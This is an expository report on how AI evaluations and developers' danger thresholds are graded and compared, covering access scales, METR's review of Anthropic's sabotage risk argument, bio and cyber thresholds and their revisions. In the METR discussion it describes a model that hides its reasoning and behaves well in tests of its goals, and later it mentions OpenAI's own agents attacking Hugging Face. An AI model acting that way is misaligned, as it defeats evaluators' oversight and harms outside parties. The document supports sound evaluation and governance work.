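| **Model access** | Queries to the model, to versions saved during training and to versions without refusal training; its written reasoning; the ability to switch off safety filters | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; the probability of each word; the filters' responses | A full view of the model's internal workings; training towards goals the evaluator defines; full access to the filters |
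| **Training data** | Topics left out, hazardous topics included, subjects covered in later training, and the model's intended behaviour | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the company selected it |
| **Deployment** | The model's standing instructions, tools and permissions | Tool configurations and settings used when the model runs | The design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
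| **Internal tests** | The company's statements about its tests | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| **Safety measures** | A list of measures, and how the filters work and perform | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data and rules for employees' access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | No increase in the minimum | More than 20 business days |
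| **Matching standard in the EU Code** | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Code names three standards by which access might qualify. Best practice is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. The state of the art goes beyond that, to the forefront of research and technology, and more innovative methods go further still. Charnock and colleagues say only that they "believe" their levels correspond to these standards, and they note that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance.

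The suggested levels are AL1 for minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. Even AL1 would improve on some recent practice, since outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tying the levels to current practice also makes them unstable. AL2 adds no requirements on training data because no frontier company appears to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. If one did, the state of the art would advance, and AL2 would no longer match the Code unless it changed too. Charnock and colleagues expect to correct the levels over time, so an evaluator who reports "AL2" would need to specify the edition of the scale.

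Neither METR nor Charnock and colleagues placed the review on this scale, so any placement is an inference from METR's account. Judged by time, the review easily passes AL1, because more than 45 weekdays passed between its start and the last version of Anthropic's report. But those days include time spent waiting for answers and revisions, and METR does not report how many hours it worked.

The information METR received doesn't fit a single level. Sample data from Anthropic's tests goes beyond the company statements required at AL1, and the unredacted report included technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data. But METR doesn't say whether it received some more basic items, such as the model's standing instructions. METR's access to the model is also unclear. The checklist included a question to Anthropic about whether that access was good enough to bring out the model's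 best performance, but the answer is confidential.

Because the levels are cumulative, the published evidence does not establish even AL1. Judging METR's access by that result would be misleading, since the scale was designed for tests of dangerous abilities and METR was reviewing an argument. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. An assessor who mainly checks claims may need internal documents more than access to the model's internals.

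AAL-1 and AL1 both involve "black-box" access, but they are not equivalent. Brundage and colleagues let an AAL-1 auditor see the scores a model gives to possible next words, while Charnock and colleagues class those scores as "grey-box" access and introduce word probabilities only at AL2. The definitions differ even though the two papers came out in the same month and share two authors.

Deep access combined with a short engagement causes a larger mismatch. An audit with full access to a model's internals for only three weeks fits AAL-3 on access but AAL-1 on duration. On the Access Levels, the same audit has AL3 model access, but its 15 business days are too few even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues say developers need not provide the same level of access on every dimension, which suggests reporting a profile such as "model access AL3, time below AL1". They also caution that one type of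 access can't simply replace another.

### On a four-point rating

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), proposes a framework for assessing AI systems in ordinary organizations, from the decision to build a system to monitoring after launch. An assessor interviews people ranging from the organization's leaders to those the system affects, then uses a "maturity matrix" to compare both the process and its results with best practice at each stage. Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They regard the results as early evidence that the framework is usable and can find problems specific to each system.

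Kim and colleagues use "assurance" to mean a constructive process that can run throughout development and includes auditing, rather than a degree of confidence, as the accountants use it.

The framework's report template draws on business accounting, where auditors choose among four opinions. An unmodified, or "clean", opinion means that the auditor had enough evidence and found nothing seriously wrong. The other three depend on what went wrong and how far it spreads:

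| | Limited to one part of the accounts | Affects the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor found a serious error** | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| **The auditor could not get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A four-point rating for AI systems could use the same opinions. Suppose an assessor gives an opinion on each stage of a system's life, and the weakest stage sets the overall result. A city uses a tool to decide which housing repairs are most urgent. The assessor finds the design, data and launch in good order but can't see any records of how the city monitors the tool. The first three stages each get a clean opinion, but monitoring gets a disclaimer, so the whole system does too.

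Suppose the city hands over the records, and they show that nobody has monitored the tool for a year. Monitoring gets an adverse opinion, and the whole system again gets the same one. Accountants don't rank adverse opinions against disclaimers, so anyone turning the four opinions into a scale has to decide whether a confirmed failure is worse than a lack of evidence. A qualified opinion is even harder to interpret because it can result from either. A reader who sees only "qualified" can't tell whether the organization needs to fix something or give the assessor more evidence.

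The four-point rating combines access with compliance, whereas the AAL scale grades only confidence. Missing records would lower both, but clear proof that nobody monitors the tool would lower only the four-point rating, because the auditor could be very confident of that finding.

On this illustrative scale, METR's review would probably produce a "qualified" rating. METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power, so the evidence for the development stage would have a gap. Under the weakest-stage rule, that gap would determine Opus 4's overall rating. This placement is again an inference, and METR reasoned differently. It recorded significant issues with parts of Anthropic's argument but judged that none of them changed the main conclusion, with which it agreed.

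Which approach is better depends on how the parts of an argument fit together. Suppose an argument rests on three independent claims, with probabilities $p_1 = 0.9$, $p_2 = 0.7$ and $p_3 = 0.7$ of being true. If the conclusion needs all three, its probability is

$$p_1 p_2 p_3 = 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.441$$

If any one of them is enough, it is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3) = 1-0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.991$$

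The weakest-claim rule gives 0.7 in both cases, which is too high when every claim is needed and too low when the claims back each other up.

Anthropic's argument is closer to the second case, since METR thought the model's limited abilities kept the risk low even if the other two claims were somewhat doubtful. But the claims are not fully independent. A model that can pursue bad goals without writing them down could both hide its reasoning and behave well in tests of its goals. If the second and third claims in the example always failed together, the probability that all three fail would rise from 0.9% to 3%. The argument from limited abilities will weaken as models improve. METR recommended that Anthropic find ways to set upper bounds on what models can do in tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

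The table sets out the three translations. Only the AAL placement comes from a published source.

| Scale | Place of METR's review | Where the translation is clean | Where it is ambiguous | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL** | AAL-1, according to Brundage and colleagues | Length and reliance on company statements | No new tests, but unusually detailed documents | METR's agreement that the risk is low |
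| **Access Levels** | No single level (inference) | Elapsed time | Model access is unknown, and information is uneven | METR's conclusion and how well it reasoned |
| **Illustrative four-point rating** | "Qualified" (inference) | METR states what it could not verify | How much one gap should count | Whether the problem is a fault or missing evidence |

A reader could not reconstruct the review from any of these labels. "AAL-1" does not show that METR agreed with Anthropic, and "qualified" makes that agreement harder to see. Results on a common scale would therefore have to include the review's conclusion as well as the level.

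### What a report has to disclose

A reader can attempt these translations only because METR explained its process in unusual detail. Several groups have tried to make such disclosure routine. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes that every evaluation come with a summary under six headings: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. The scope and access headings would help most in placing a report on the AAL scale or the Access Levels, while the integrity heading would show whether the developer could influence the findings.

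AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their payment can't depend on the results. They must also be free to choose their methods. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the system. It also recommends that they see the system's standing instructions, information about its training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses, where relevant.

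Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund outside checks of whether readers can place audit reports on the AAL scale. The checkers would also assess whether someone with similar access could reproduce the work and look for four AEF-1 items: who the evaluator was, what the evaluation covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and on publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing the results at least quarterly.

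METR's review would do well on most of these items. It names the evaluator and the scope, lists the documents METR received, gives dates and describes the nondisclosure agreement. It also assesses Anthropic's redactions and reports that only those about computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, mattered to METR's conclusions. It doesn't state the hours worked, METR's access to the models during the review, or whether Anthropic paid for the work. The first two would have narrowed the possible Access Levels, and the third would help a reader judge METR's independence.

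*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says evaluators should specify why they developed an evaluation, which risks it tests for and the contexts to which its results apply. If a report clearly stated that an assessment reviews an argument, for example, readers would know not to place it on a scale designed for tests of dangerous abilities.

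Finally, a report must identify the exact version of whatever it assessed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it published one review of the version dated February 11 and another of a version it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised a further review if any differences materially affected its opinions. Until Anthropic made that update, a reader who paired the second review with the public report would have applied METR's conclusions to the wrong version.

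## Developers' own danger thresholds and their revisions

Anthropic wrote its own autonomy threshold and decided that Claude Opus 4 had not reached it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set their own capability thresholds.

The table shortens the wording that defines each level for biological or chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's short names for its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds.

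| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological or chemical weapons, lower level** | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and to deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Uplift Level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
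| **Biological or chemical weapons, upper level** | CB-2: can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a novel weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | None |
| **Cyberattack, lower level** | None | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Uplift Level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
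| **Cyberattack, upper level** | None | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | None |

Comparing thresholds by label alone can be misleading, because Google DeepMind calls each of its thresholds a "Critical Capability Level". A Google model that reaches one in cybersecurity may be no more capable than an OpenAI model rated High.

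Anthropic's boxes for cyberattack are empty, but in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the model the most capable it had evaluated on cyber tasks, far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in skills such as developing exploits. A mapping should therefore leave Anthropic's cyber level blank rather than "low", which readers would take as a finding that its models are weak at cyberattack.

### Comparing CB-1 and CB-2 with High and Critical

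Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High look like the same threshold. Both concern people with some technical training but no special expertise. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such training, and OpenAI describes a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

However, CB-1 covers deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining it, while High covers only creating a known threat. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but not spreading it might reach High but not CB-1.

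The baselines differ too. OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic states no baseline for CB-1, and for CB-2 it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose 5% of novices would succeed at some task with the tools of 2021, 10% with the best models of 2023 and 20% with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate against the older baseline but doubles it against the newer one. Two careful testers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the help was "significant", which neither company has defined numerically.

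The upper levels are further apart. Anthropic's CB-2 describes a model that replaces an expert, while the first part of OpenAI's Critical level describes one that helps an expert. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which lacks only one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the remaining work. A model might greatly help a specialist without being able to replace one, in which case it would reach Critical but not CB-2.

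A model would also reach OpenAI's Critical level if it could run laboratory equipment and make a biological threat by itself. The threat need not be new, so such a model would qualify even if it could only follow published methods, which would not be enough for CB-2.

The companies also describe different amounts of harm. Anthropic restricts CB-2 to weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. OpenAI's framework covers severe harms in general, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

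The two schemes are most alike in how they treat safeguards. Both companies try to judge what a model could do without them, and OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, so neither scale measures the risk from the product customers use. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 and the more widely available Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to it. One capability finding covers both products, although an unvetted user could do more harm with Mythos.

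Comparing companies' safeguards is not a reliable way to align their scales. Developers often act before a model reaches a threshold, so two models under equally strict safeguards may be at different levels. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and novel weapons for Mythos 5, even though it had concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. The post proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model has removed.

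A model that has reached CB-1 has probably reached High, since it can help with deployment as well as creation, and a model at CB-2 could very likely help novices too. The reverse doesn't follow in either case. Neither CB-2 nor Critical implies the other, and a table that put them in the same row without a warning would be wrong. Google DeepMind's single level is even harder to place because it covers actors with low to medium resources, who fall somewhere between the novices of CB-1 and the well-funded team of CB-2.

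### When a developer "cannot rule out" an ability

Many findings on these scales are precautionary. The developer assigns a level because its tests could not rule out the corresponding ability, even though they did not show that the model has it. Such a finding is a bound on what the model can do, and recording it as a measurement in a mapping would overstate what the tests showed.

Suppose testers can say only that a model's ability lies between a low estimate $l$ and a high estimate $u$, and that the threshold is at $c$. There are three possible findings:

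$$\text{reached: } l \ge c \qquad \text{not reached: } u < c \qquad \text{cannot rule out: } l < c \le u$$

With a threshold of 60, a developer whose thorough tests put the model between 50 and 55 would report "not reached". A developer with weaker tests might put the same model between 40 and 70 and treat it as having reached the threshold. A third developer with the same weak tests might raise the level only on positive evidence, and report that it found none. The label for the same model therefore depends on the quality of the tests and on how the developer handles uncertainty.

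In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, so the finding on the scale should read "High or below". In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a then unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

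At that point the correct entry for Astra was "High or Critical". OpenAI nevertheless acted as if the model were Critical and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1 it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had become more certain, so the entry would have changed from two levels to one even if the model had stayed the same. By November, when CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on a specialized model for security researchers, OpenAI was giving the rating without qualification.

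Anthropic's wording distinguishes between treating a model as having a capability and judging that it has it. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" them. Recording both results only as "CB-1" would lose this distinction. Similarly, according to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out in 2025 that the model gave the kind of help that called for its third level of safeguards, and it deployed the model under those safeguards.

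A finding that a model has not reached a threshold can also be uncertain. Anthropic said its judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed several automated tests relevant to CB-1 but only one relevant to CB-2. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* system card, an outside critique, argues that most of Anthropic's later finding rests on human testers, who found the model weak in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These are reasonable things to test, but the results depend heavily on who the testers are, so another group of experts might reach the opposite conclusion about whether the same model meets the threshold.

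*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card covers a single model, while the statement to investors concerns where the company's research is going.

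Days before, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An entry that reads only "threshold met, November 2026" would not show whether the finding concerned a model or a company, or whether it was based on observation, precaution or a forecast.

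### One simulated attack, two companies' models

Comparing the definitions in developers' policies has limits, and a shared test can supply evidence that the policies lack. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in 6 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 3 of 10.

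This puts the two models on one scale, because both were given the same task by the same tester, and neither the task nor the tester belongs to a developer. The comparison is rough because each model had only ten runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and about 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good at the task, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 37% of such comparisons. The results show that both models can sometimes complete a long attack, but they only weakly favour Mythos Preview.

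The shared test also allows a cautious guess about Anthropic's missing cyber level. OpenAI says it assessed the models before Astra at High, not Critical. If GPT-5.5 belongs at High, then Mythos Preview, which did at least as well on the shared test, probably belongs at High or above on OpenAI's scale. But one task doesn't test everything in OpenAI's definition of High, which also covers finding valuable flaws in real software.

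The results don't show where the boundaries between OpenAI's levels lie. To find the success rates that correspond to High and Critical, AISI would have to run the same attack with models clearly below and clearly above each threshold. Even then, success on a simulated network would be indirect evidence about the hardened real-world systems named in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Testing can't align the two companies' cyber levels, since Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The test has no bearing on biology, where linking CB-1 and High would require a separate anchor, such as a trial in which novices worked with both companies' models.

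### Reading old findings after a revision

All three companies have changed their thresholds, and each change affects what a reader can do with earlier findings.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI scored models both before and after safeguards. Version 2 (April 2025) kept only High and Critical and defined both by capability. An old "low" or "medium" rating can be converted to "below High", but the conversion loses the difference between them and can't be reversed. "High" is easier to misread, because the first version barred OpenAI from releasing a model that remained at high risk after safeguards, while the second allows the release of a High model if its safeguards are good enough.

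Some old ratings have no equivalent in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk overall because of its persuasion score, but version 2 has no persuasion category. The old weapons category gave a single rating for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI has since moved the last two to a list of research areas, and the old rating can't be divided among the four.

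OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described the two remaining levels as clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities could introduce new ones. The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including limiting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced because the old Critical level for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical post, objected that version 2 specifies no level of assurance for safeguards. Two models could both pass as "High, with sufficient safeguards" after very different amounts of checking.

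Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Version 3.0 also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research. Findings on Google's earlier models have no entry for manipulation because the threshold did not yet exist.

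Version 3.0 also redefined Cyber Uplift Level 1 while keeping its name. Version 2.0 had set the level at a reduction of ten times or more in the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack, whereas version 3.0 defined it by additional expected harm at severe scale. A model could meet either definition without meeting the other, for example by cutting costs tenfold for attackers who still do little damage. Findings made under the old definition therefore can't be carried over without re-examining the evidence.

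Google's newer reports are long, but outsiders may still be unable to interpret their results. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's safety report is 217 pages long and that Google, in its summary, could not rule out various thresholds. He complains that he often found scores with no way to tell what they meant.

Anthropic has revised its policy most often, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and has kept a public log of the changes. The first version used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) for both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 an ASL referred only to a set of safeguards. Readers of early reports therefore have to check whether "ASL-2" describes a model's capabilities or its safeguards.

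Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that some evaluations in its first year of testing lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Still, a "not reached" result from that period rests on weaker elicitation than the same result does today.

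Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and instead of defining future safeguards as lists of controls, it asks developers to make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. The threshold for helping people with basic training kept similar wording but no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The 2025 finding on Claude Opus 4 can be read as "CB-1 or below" with fair confidence, because the tests behind it were mostly about biology.

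Anthropic then reworded CB-2 in May. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes the older wording as focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach. If it is, old and new findings convert in only one direction. A model that fell short of CB-2 in April would also fall short under the May wording, but one that fell short in June might have reached the older threshold. Mythos 5 is an obvious candidate because it gives significant help to well-resourced attackers.

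Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. In April it explained that the threshold refers to doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase ($9 \times 9$). In July it added that a model would not meet the threshold if it only offset other factors that were slowing progress. Under the July wording, a model could make its developers far more productive without crossing the threshold, so readers can infer little about a model's usefulness in the laboratory from a July finding of "not crossed".

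### Why developers revise, and what critics object to

Anthropic gives two arguments for version 3.0. The first is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The second is about measurement and bears directly on any common scale. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the company's view that biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made thresholds hard to use as bright lines. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold called for assessments "more subjective than we would like".

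In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argues that the company broke promises others had relied on, making it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other in future. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

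Both sides are partly right, because the old commitments and the old measurements depended on each other. A promise to stop at a threshold means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But a company that judges its own uncertain evidence and can also reword the threshold has two ways to avoid an unwelcome finding. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that flexible arguments are a problem because developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It says it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

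OpenAI seems to be heading in a similar direction. After the trouble with Astra and an attack by its own agents on the AI company Hugging Face, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and safety reviews at each stage from training to release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. The answer depends on the model, the safeguards and the setting together, so it will be harder to compare with another company's finding than a capability level alone would be.

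### Grading the policies themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, the paper gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

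Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 70%, their averages would be 50% and 40%, but the peer ceiling would be 75%.

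| Part of the policy | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, which contains the thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This helps explain why CB-1 and High are so hard to align. Two definitions can share most of their words and still have different cut scores if developers haven't specified how much harm or help meets the threshold.

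The percentages are scores for documents and shouldn't be read as risk or assurance levels. Stelling and colleagues caution that companies may not do what they have written, that the study assessed the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. A company with a vague policy could still have careful testers. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3.0. Because the criteria favour commitments that outsiders can check in advance, the rewritten version might score lower even if the company's safeguards had improved.

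Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification. They want change logs with reasons, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Anthropic's log meets much of this request, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on the new thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Readers can learn from such a log that a threshold moved and why, but someone still has to reassess the original evidence or test an older model again to learn where it would fall under the new wording.

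## Methods that turn test results into levels

Developers could avoid some of this reassessment by defining levels that do not depend on one policy's wording or one test's questions. Irregular, a company that sells security evaluations of AI models, has published a procedure for converting success rates into capability levels. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have built scales that rate what answering a question requires. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, has outlined a standard for comparing safeguards against biological misuse.

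### From success rates to a capability level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* starts with a set of tasks grouped by difficulty. Each task should be easy to score, require clearly stated skills and run under controlled, reproducible conditions. Testers run the model on each task several times, because models perform inconsistently, and calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each difficulty level.

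When testers plot these percentages against task difficulty, the curve usually starts near 100% on easy tasks, falls through a middle zone and ends near zero. To turn the curve into one number, they choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. Irregular accepts that this discards information but argues that people making decisions often need a single number.

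Suppose a tester has ten hacking tasks at each of five difficulty levels and runs each task five times. The results below are invented.

| Difficulty | Successful attempts out of 50 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 98% |
| 2 | 43 | 86% |
| 3 | 24 | 48% |
| 4 | 8 | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 2% |

The curve crosses 10% between levels 4 and 5. If the tester joins the points with straight lines, the model's capability level is

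$$4 + \frac{16 - 10}{16 - 2} \approx 4.4$$

With a 50% cutoff instead, the same results give about 2.9. A tester who reports only whole levels would place the model at level 4 with the 10% cutoff and at level 2 with the 50% cutoff.

A low cutoff makes sense when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. But if the first failure would alert the defenders, the success rate of a single attempt matters more, and a higher cutoff may be reasonable.

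The capability level then goes into a separate risk assessment. Irregular points out that an attacker can usually carry out a threat in several ways, each requiring a different combination of skills. A model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one combination. For example, a model that can only write spear-phishing messages (deceptive messages aimed at particular people) is irrelevant to the threat of autonomous attacks on large corporate networks. The risk changes dramatically if the model also has basic skill in exploiting software flaws and moving from one computer to the next. Averaging the skills would hide this, because a high score for phishing could offset an inability to move through the network.

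Other testers could easily adopt these steps, but they would not necessarily get comparable levels. The procedure takes the difficulty of each task as given, so one firm's level 4 could be another's level 3. The two firms would need to share some tasks to check whether their levels match. Irregular also recommends tailoring threat models to each client's priorities, so two clients could receive the same capability level for a model but different risk levels. That may suit the clients, but it makes a common scale harder to establish. Irregular has a commercial interest in the method's acceptance, and its post includes no data on whether two testers would reach the same level.

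### Rating what each question demands

A difficulty scale would be easier to share if it applied to any question from any test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed such scales for written questions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

The method uses 18 rubrics, written guides that define demand levels from 0 (none) to 5+ and give three example questions for each level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of broad fields such as the natural sciences. Another covers how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorized a common one. The last covers how long the question takes, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they require no better arithmetic. A separate number measures how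 hard it is to guess the answer.

The same question can be demanding on one scale and trivial on another. In the Sally–Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test taker has to realize that Sally will look for it where she left it. The question may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues related the levels to the human population so that a 4 on one scale would be comparable with a 4 on another. With each step up, a tenth as many people should be able to answer, so roughly one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. This is only a rule of thumb. Some of the researchers applied the rubrics themselves, but they did not give the questions to a sample of the public to check the proportions.

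Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and then ran 15 models on them. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they calculate its success rate at each demand level, leaving out questions that demand more on any other scale. Otherwise, a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic and appear to know less chemistry than it does. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates:

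$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here $d$ is the demand level, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $a$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as demand rises. When $d$ equals $\theta$, the model has an even chance of success, so a model with an ability of 4 should solve about half the questions at level 4. In practice, Zhou and colleagues estimate ability from the area under the curve, which usually gives the same value.

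Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. If $a$ were 1.5, an illustrative value, the model would correctly answer about 88% of level 3 questions and 26% of level 5 questions.

The model correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the test repeated its level 5 questions 500 times, this percentage would fall below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. An ability should therefore depend much less on the mix of questions than a percentage does.

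This helps explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although their creators describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's ability levels in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires at most level 2 on any of these scales, whereas a typical OlymMATH Hard question requires about level 4 and sometimes level 5.

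### How well the ratings predict success

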